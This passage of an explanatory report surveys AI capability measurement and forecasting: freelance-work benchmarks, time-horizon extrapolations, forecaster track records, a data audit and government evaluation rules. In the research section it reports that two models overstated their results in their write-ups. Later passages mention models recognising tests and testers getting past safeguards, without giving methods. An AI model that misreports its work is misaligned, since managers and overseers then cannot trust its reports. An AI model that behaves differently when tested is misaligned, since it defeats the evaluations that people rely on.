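| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | Anthropic |

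Chance cannot explain the rise. With about 240 projects, the 95% interval around 41.3% runs from roughly 35% to 47%.

Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better test conditions rather than better models. The original spending limit was $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. It also gave the models up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised each piece of work until it accepted the work or the money ran out. These changes make the test more like real use, since a customer would also choose a good setup.

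The 41.3% needs more caution because it comes from the company that sells the model and is more than double the previous version's score. In its favour, Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 is close to the Center for AI Safety's figure for Fable 5, so Anthropic's test was probably not much more generous. A score published by the index's organisers would be better evidence.

#### Why people still do the judging

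The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI. It set the AI judge's strictness so that the judge's results matched human verdicts on four older models, then used the judge to evaluate two newer ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

One project shows what an AI judge can miss. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model. To notice the flaws in the 3D model, a judge has to open the file in the right program and look around, a kind of task AI agents are still bad at.

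The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could still help a developer choose between two versions.

#### What the index leaves out

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether something worked, so a model that scored 100% might still be a poor tutor or project manager. They also left out some work that their website could not display properly, such as back-end programming.

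The index's results also don't fit the idea of a time horizon. The Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

### Research and office work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested two models on work with less guidance than a freelance brief provides. Their task was to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

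Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This matters as much as the low scores, because a manager relying on the write-ups would have thought the research had gone better than it had. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent such a method.

Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job, because a report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be useless until somebody fixes the rest. METR's reviewers found the same problem with code that passed its tests.

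Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a later round in which none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small organisation assessing its own kind of work, but the people who set the standard would also have to use the results.

### Is the gap growing?

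In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

Such a gap is plausible because companies train models partly by letting them attempt problems that a program can mark, then reinforcing whatever scored well. METR suggested in 2025 that this could make models improve fastest on those problems. It added that the gap need not last if AI judges became good enough to mark messier work. In mid-2026, the Remote Labor Index's AI judge was not good enough to set a pass mark. But a critic that makes mistakes can still be useful, and the Center for AI Safety found that its AI critic improved the models' work.

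The direct evidence that the gap is growing is weak. In METR's study with maintainers, scores rose more slowly under human review than under automatic tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

The Remote Labor Index, however, suggests that AI is improving at work that people have to assess because no program can mark it reliably. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. SWE-bench Verified could not have risen that much, because models already solved more than 70% of it in 2025, so comparing the two gains slightly favours the index.

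However, "open-ended" covers two kinds of work. A freelance project needs a person to judge the result, but the client has already decided what to make and supplied the files. Research also requires someone to decide which question is worth asking and when an answer is good enough. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is better supported for research. Models fell far short of the human training method in Epoch's test, and in November 2026 METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, even as time horizons kept growing.

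So there is good evidence of a large gap in research and similar work, but not yet good evidence that it is growing, because nobody has measured such work in the same way for long enough. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI, it failed all of them. Newer models scored 65% on Epoch's later set, but the two results can't be compared directly to measure progress, because the tasks had changed and the models could now earn partial credit.

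## How well do capability trends forecast AI progress?

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's benchmark scores, even when they knew that scores were rising fast. Their record is more mixed on what those scores would lead to outside the tests. The most important forecasts are about events such as AI taking over AI research, and much of the evidence for them is extrapolated from trends in test results.

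### Three methods

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to extend a trend. A single benchmark saturates too soon for this, so an index that combines many benchmarks works better. The best models gained 0.55 points a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) on the index that Ho and colleagues built. Extending that trend for three years gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

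Ho and colleagues convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The 17 weeks is a rough figure. An error of 0.2 index points halves or doubles the horizon, and their published formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock time or 48 working weeks. They call the forecast naive because it ignores whatever is driving the trend.

Another method links capability to computing power. The forecaster estimates how fast computing power is growing, how much capability each increase has added, and how much more computing power a given ability would need. Better software lets developers do more with the same chips, so forecasters often combine computing power and software efficiency into "effective compute". Suppose that each year computing power grows fourfold and software becomes three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows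 twelvefold a year, so an ability that needs 1,000 times today's amount is 2.8 years away, and one that needs 100,000 times today's amount is 4.6 years away.

Misjudging the requirement by a factor of 100 therefore moves the date by less than two years, as long as growth continues. A slowdown matters more, because the thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years if effective compute grew only threefold a year.

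The remaining method is to survey experts, which is easy, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time businesses would need to adopt the machines hardly justifies the 69-year gap. In a survey only a year before, the median for outperforming humans at every task had been 2060.

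Forecasting tournaments improve on surveys by asking questions with a deadline and scoring the answers. Many also recruit superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, usually about politics and economics.

### From two working days to a working month

METR's reading for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, taking a working year as 2,000. To get from one to the other, the horizon has to double

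log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 times.

At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 4.3 months, that takes about 14.5 months, until around mid-2027. At the older rate of one every seven months, it takes nearly two years. The starting point is uncertain too, because METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 4.3 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
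| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | late 2027 | late 2028 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | late 2026 | early 2027 |

At the faster rate, uncertainty about the trend line's starting point shifts the forecast date by almost a year, slightly more than switching between the two rates does. Some estimates are even less certain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or 15 months at the faster rate.

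The forecast also depends on the reliability required. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the best 80% horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, reached three hours in April 2026. Reaching a working month would take 5.8 more doublings, which would happen around May 2028 if each took 4.3 months.

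On METR's harder tasks, GPT-6 Astra has since reached a time horizon of roughly a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, that rate gives a forecast of spring 2027. This forecast uses a new set of tasks, so it doesn't confirm the earlier one.

Each of these dates is for when METR's fitted curve would give an AI a 50% chance of completing self-contained computing tasks that take a skilled newcomer a month (167 hours). A company could still be unable to hand month-long projects to that AI. Most of the range from 16 to 167 hours also lies beyond the longest task in METR's version 1.1 suite.

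The shortage of hard tasks has also made the evidence for the trend partly circular. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. Drawing partly on earlier trends, METR judged the model roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but the judgement is not new evidence that the trend continued.

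*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from inside two companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam converted from index scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster rate. If the gap stayed constant, a forecaster could correct for it by adding two years, but Naam finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones. Four months is a short record, and the extrapolated horizons aren't direct METR measurements. The comparison is still a good reason not to read "a working month" on the chart as a month of ordinary work.

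### What forecasters expected, and what happened

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a prize contest for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the best system reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. The forecast was too high on a third benchmark, which tested recognition of images deliberately altered to cause errors.

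Forecasts on a larger set of questions show a similar split. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, whose questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

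These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so the forecasts looked unbiased overall.

The forecasts weren't very accurate either. Metaculus gives a score of zero to a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range, and a higher score to one that puts more probability on the true answer. The tournament's average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all comparable questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. Accuracy did not improve with more forecasters, although every question had at least 25. Some of the questions were weak measures of AI. For example, the computing questions covered the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

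The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with subject experts in a tournament from June to October 2022. In 2025, it scored their forecasts for MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters typically expected the gold medal in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

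Todd found the same order when scoring the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually arrived in six to 18 months. Todd had joined one of the institute's forecasting panels in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most members did, but still underestimated the scores on both mathematics and coding benchmarks.

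| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% (prize contest) | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% (prize contest) | 67.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2035 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
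| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Scoring forecasts early makes it more likely that they will be found too low than too high. By October 2026, results can already have exceeded a forecast for the end of the year, but it is too soon to show that a forecast was too high. The early benchmark results are so far above the forecasts that waiting until the end of the year would not change the conclusion. The bias matters more for revenue. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd admits may be too high.

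Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

The institute's panel still gives distant dates for broader milestones. In its June 2026 results, forecasters estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The record in the table suggests that such dates are more likely to be too late than too early. It can't show by how much, because slow progress in a single occupation would delay this milestone, and none of the benchmarks covers every occupation.

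AI systems may soon be useful forecasters themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best bots trailed professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but are now statistically level with them. Choosing good bots mattered, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question in the summer of 2026. The questions were general, so the result doesn't show that bots would forecast AI progress any better than people have.

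### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a forecaster can know that progress is fast and still greatly underestimate it. Epoch AI built this mathematics benchmark with funding from OpenAI and added the hardest tier in July 2025, when the best score on that tier was about 5%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier.

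A straight line is the wrong shape for such a rise. Suppose that the log-odds of solving a problem had increased by the same amount every month between those two scores. The score would have followed this path:

| Months after July 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

A forecaster who extended a straight line through the first three months of scores would have predicted about 66% after fourteen months. The first score alone, 5%, could show that AI was bad at these problems, but not how quickly that would change.

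Todd forecast that models would score 32% on the benchmark as a whole by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They actually scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Measured in log-odds, scores rose three to four times as fast over those nine months as Todd's two forecasts implied.

Todd blames two mistakes. The first was treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. The second was often forecasting progress halfway between the old trend and the faster trend of 2024. This was sensible in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress would last, but the faster trend continued.

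Todd had also expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new mathematics, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium ones by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra nearly finished FrontierMath's hardest tier. Benchmark results in mathematics did point to a real achievement, though if anything they did so late. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof can be checked even if nobody knew the answer beforehand.

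### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known predictions instead overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent forecasts, of which five had been settled by August. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so this one-in-five success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general. But all four failed predictions were about AI replacing or surpassing people, while the successful one was about a result on a fixed set of exam problems.

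Specialists who follow the trend closely have also been too optimistic. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without large jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months after that date.

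*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the non-profit AI Futures Project in April 2025, described AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at 65% of its pace. They later raised the figure to 75%, and by August the project's estimate was 70–90%. The scenario was therefore somewhat too fast, but still one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. It was too slow on revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

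### Exponential or S-curve?

No exponential trend continues for ever, so forecasters need to know whether a slowdown will come soon enough to affect their forecasts. In February 2026 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released a preprint arguing that METR's trend was an S-curve about to level off. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, replies that on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that stayed on the exponential trend, "effectively debunking the paper in real time".

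The reply is right about the imminent plateau. METR's reading rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. Newsroom America describes METR's November update as showing some capabilities still on an exponential path. But two new models could not have ruled out an S-curve with a higher ceiling, because the two shapes are almost identical at first. A standard S-curve for the horizon H at time t is

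H = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the date when H reaches half of K. Far below the ceiling, this is very nearly an exponential. When the horizon is at 10% of the ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher than the S-curve. At the halfway point it is twice as high. METR's interval for Mythos Preview was more than sixfold from end to end, so a single reading could not have revealed even a twofold shortfall. The chart would probably show the bend only some time after it had begun.

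For that reason, arguments about causes are more helpful than fitting another curve. One argument for a slowdown is that recent gains came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems that a program can mark. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the available computing power, companies can't keep increasing it at the same rate. Some forecasters expected the slowdown to begin in 2026, but it hasn't appeared in METR's figures.

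An opposing argument is that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The reasoning, which Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One reader objected that this isn't true of people, since finishing a multi-week task doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting years. The objection is fair, but people may not be a good guide to how AI skills develop.

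The evidence is better for acceleration that has already happened, but the acceleration is narrower than the charts suggest. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, which gives models no outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Forecasters should be more willing to extend the fast trend to next year's coding scores than to work that a program can't grade.

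### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times in 2026, each time bringing them closer. The first revision concerned the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new task suite and newly tested models. He also cut the 80% time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The second change was a judgement about how time horizons relate to the milestone, which more horizon data could not have settled.

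By August the project wanted a better foundation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extend the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates were that AI doubled a programmer's speed, that the gain above normal speed would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

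log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

That gives May 2028. The weak point is the twofold speed-up, which rests partly on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity, something METR's trials found developers can badly misjudge. Forecasts that combined several methods had medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

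The project revised its forecasts again on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

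The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling (2^0.8) gives a speed-up of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. They then used several methods to find a new date:

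| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

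Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. The full model includes that acceleration, but its forecast date moves later when we add an estimate that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May.

The agreement between the methods offers limited reassurance, because much of the evidence comes from one company over a few months. The bottom of METR's range is 1.3 times the earlier rate, and an increase that small would need little explanation. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

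The direction of the revision is still reasonable. The model gave a 4% chance to the outcome METR now considers most likely, so it needs changing unless METR is wrong. But the group's forecasts have moved so far within a year that one more report could move them again. The spread of dates is therefore more useful to a planner than 2027 itself.

### An audit of the data

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI progress but instead wrote *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, which explains why the public data would not support such a forecast. Costa collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, and a forecaster needs both figures for the same system to link capability to computing power.

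All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. The companies with the strongest models have stopped disclosing the information a compute-based forecast needs most, so the missing figures can't be treated as random.

The evidence also comes from few sources. Of 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. Any bias in METR's tasks or scoring would affect all 52 results.

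Finally, results from successive versions of a test are not directly comparable. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its suite. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing METR's doubling time of 165 days on the old tasks by 1.2 gives about 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reported on the new ones. A forecaster who combined old and new results without adjusting for this difference would mistake some of the effect of changing the tasks for progress.

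For another pair of tests, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the relationship between scores depended on the scale used. Among six systems scored on both tests, each percentage point on MMLU corresponded to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but the differences were almost equal when scores were expressed in log-odds.

The audit is most damaging to forecasts that use computing power to predict when AI will reach a given capability. With seven systems from a handful of companies, researchers can't separate the effect of more computing power from that of better methods or data, because all three improved at the same time. The audit also weakens any claim that many independent measurements support the time-horizon trend.

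Costa's audit does not undermine the finding that AI has improved quickly on METR's tasks. Costa considers those measurements valuable and does not blame the concentration on METR, whose published corrections made the audit possible. The 62 systems were chosen for this analysis, so METR's share of all AI testing is certainly smaller than 73%. Epoch's index, which draws on dozens of benchmarks, shows much the same acceleration since 2024. Forecasting next year's score on an unchanged test does not require compute figures.

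Testers could cheaply fix part of the problem by running more old models on each new suite, which would show how much of a change in the trend came from the models and how much from the tasks. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion in the scale would require about 23 to 31 systems measured on both the old and new versions of a test, while METR's comparison had seven.

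## What have governments done with capability data, and who should produce it?

Governments have mostly used capability data to stay informed, and public decisions that depended on it are hard to find. Much of the data on the strongest models comes from the companies that build them, or from testers those companies choose to give access to.

### The case for government measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments measure AI continuously, rather than calling experts together each time the technology surprised them. Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge, and Clark had moved from OpenAI to a new company, Anthropic.

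Whittlestone and Clark's main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the research project Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year NIST tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like these to run all the time, because companies keep updating their products. A government could then check products against its regulations and publish rankings for buyers, similar to the Energy Star label for energy efficiency.

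Whittlestone and Clark also suggested state-run competitions, for example to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems or to measure what industrial robots can do. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a contest for robots that pick items off shelves. Whittlestone and Clark believed that progress had been slower than the company hoped. Amazon had no duty to continue, but a government planning for automation would want to know that a field is moving slowly.

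In their plan, officials would set the questions and keep the core data and tools, and outside researchers could do much of the work. They warned that a new measurement body might produce information nobody in government used, so they wanted to start with small projects a policy team had asked for.

In the same year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a pilot covering re-identification (recognising the same person on different cameras), speaker recognition and image synthesis. CSET combined counts of research papers with benchmark results to see whether a boom in publishing came with better performance. From 2010 to 2017, a US intelligence research programme had tried to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents. CSET's method was much less ambitious, but it added benchmark results.

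Both proposals relied on public information. Whittlestone and Clark said that governments would not seek more access to a company's systems than an ordinary customer gets. This is now the weakest part of their proposal, because companies use their strongest models internally before anyone can buy them.

### Carbon dioxide, methane and cars

In 2026 Jacob Steinhardt, who launched the 2021 forecasting contest, used examples from other fields to argue that better instruments often make regulation possible. The long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide showed governments how fast the climate problem was growing. Satellite images put pressure on individual companies by letting anyone see whose site was leaking methane, and operators now repair major leaks within days. Fuel-economy standards depended on the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a laboratory test every car under the same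 conditions.

Steinhardt sees METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's figures on computing power as AI's nearest equivalent to the carbon dioxide record. Steinhardt thinks AI still lacks standard tests that a regulator could enforce and good public scores for behaviour such as flattery and deception. Such scores could embarrass companies, as the satellite images do. Steinhardt leads Transluce, a non-profit that builds such tools, so has an interest in the conclusion.

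The comparison with carbon dioxide is the weakest. Scientists have measured the same gas in the same unit since 1958, and physics connects it to warming. Steinhardt accepts that the right quantity to track is less obvious for AI. METR changed its task suite twice in 2026, and nobody knows what time horizon would make a model dangerous.

The comparison with methane is limited because a satellite can measure a company's emissions without its permission, whereas outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring methane.

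Even excellent data may not lead governments to act. They had 34 years of carbon dioxide measurements when they adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and global emissions kept rising afterwards.

Fuel-economy testing, in which cars are driven on rollers, is the most useful comparison. The US Congress passed its fuel-economy law in 1975 because of an oil crisis, and the law was enforceable because a repeatable test was available. Steinhardt expects AI to cause some disruption that suddenly makes regulation politically possible. If that happens, the tests need to be ready beforehand, because a single suite can take METR months of staff time.

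### What the rules ask for

Three government documents show how far evaluation has entered official policy. The European and Californian documents are laws, while the American plan lists instructions and intentions for federal agencies.

| | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluations using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make the model misbehave | The developer, though the European Commission can run its own tests |
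| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model | The developer, which must disclose any role for outsiders |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | Federal agencies | Guidance on evaluations, new testing facilities and tests for national-security risks | Agencies, with developers' cooperation |

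Steinhardt objects that the duty to evaluate in these rules is hard to enforce without tests that others can repeat. Developers still largely decide how to measure their own systems, so two companies could both comply and publish figures that nobody can compare, for example because they used different scaffolds.

Both laws use the computing power spent on training as their main trigger. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and it doesn't require agreement on a benchmark. But as software improves, models can reach the same ability with less computing power and fall below a fixed limit. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations to train takes about 10²⁴ two years later, well below the European limit. The EU therefore lets the Commission designate models below the limit too, partly on the basis of benchmark results. This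 is one of the few places where capability data has a formal role in law.

The Commission also has the strongest legal right to access models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States relies more on promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

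### What government testers publish

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and developers have agreed to give it early access to many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The institute's experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but this took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The report mostly describes trends instead of scoring models by name, so a buyer can't use it to choose a product, though a minister can learn a good deal from it about whether safeguards are improving.

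In autumn 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's best model did worse on nearly all of them, and agents built on its most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI named the models and described its methods, so others could check much of the work. The choice of subject was political, though, because the AI Action Plan required CAISI to examine Chinese models.

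Governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues review other people's evidence. The 2026 edition treats benchmark results as good evidence of rapid progress, but warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can endorse all of its findings without committing to any policy.

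### One chart, opposite conclusions

METR's time-horizon chart has reached a wider public than any other capability data. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a spring 2026 New York Times article published in The Star, describes how people with opposing aims use it. Technology optimists cite it as evidence that human-level AI is near, while safety advocates cite it as a warning of catastrophe. Investors study it for signs that the boom will continue or fade. Company executives have changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments.

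These groups mostly agree about the measurement but disagree about matters it does not cover. The chart shows only that models can do longer computing tasks. An investor also has to know whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres, and someone who wants to slow AI down has to show that more capable models would be dangerous and that a slowdown would help.

Some critics reject the measurement itself. The Star quotes the researcher Nathan Witkin, who called METR's method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". That goes too far, because the ranking of models stays the same under most changes to the analysis. Naam makes a narrower criticism of forecasters who extend the chart.

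Sceptics, in turn, cited METR's trial, which found that AI slowed software developers down, as proof that the coding boom was hype. The same small non-profit had supplied both camps with their favourite evidence, which is at least a sign that it publishes what it finds.

The Star reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing the rise shown in METR's chart. The chart may have helped persuade some investors, but nobody has shown that the money would have gone elsewhere without it. AI companies were already spending heavily before METR published the chart in March 2025, and their revenue has since grown very fast.

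### When did data change a decision?

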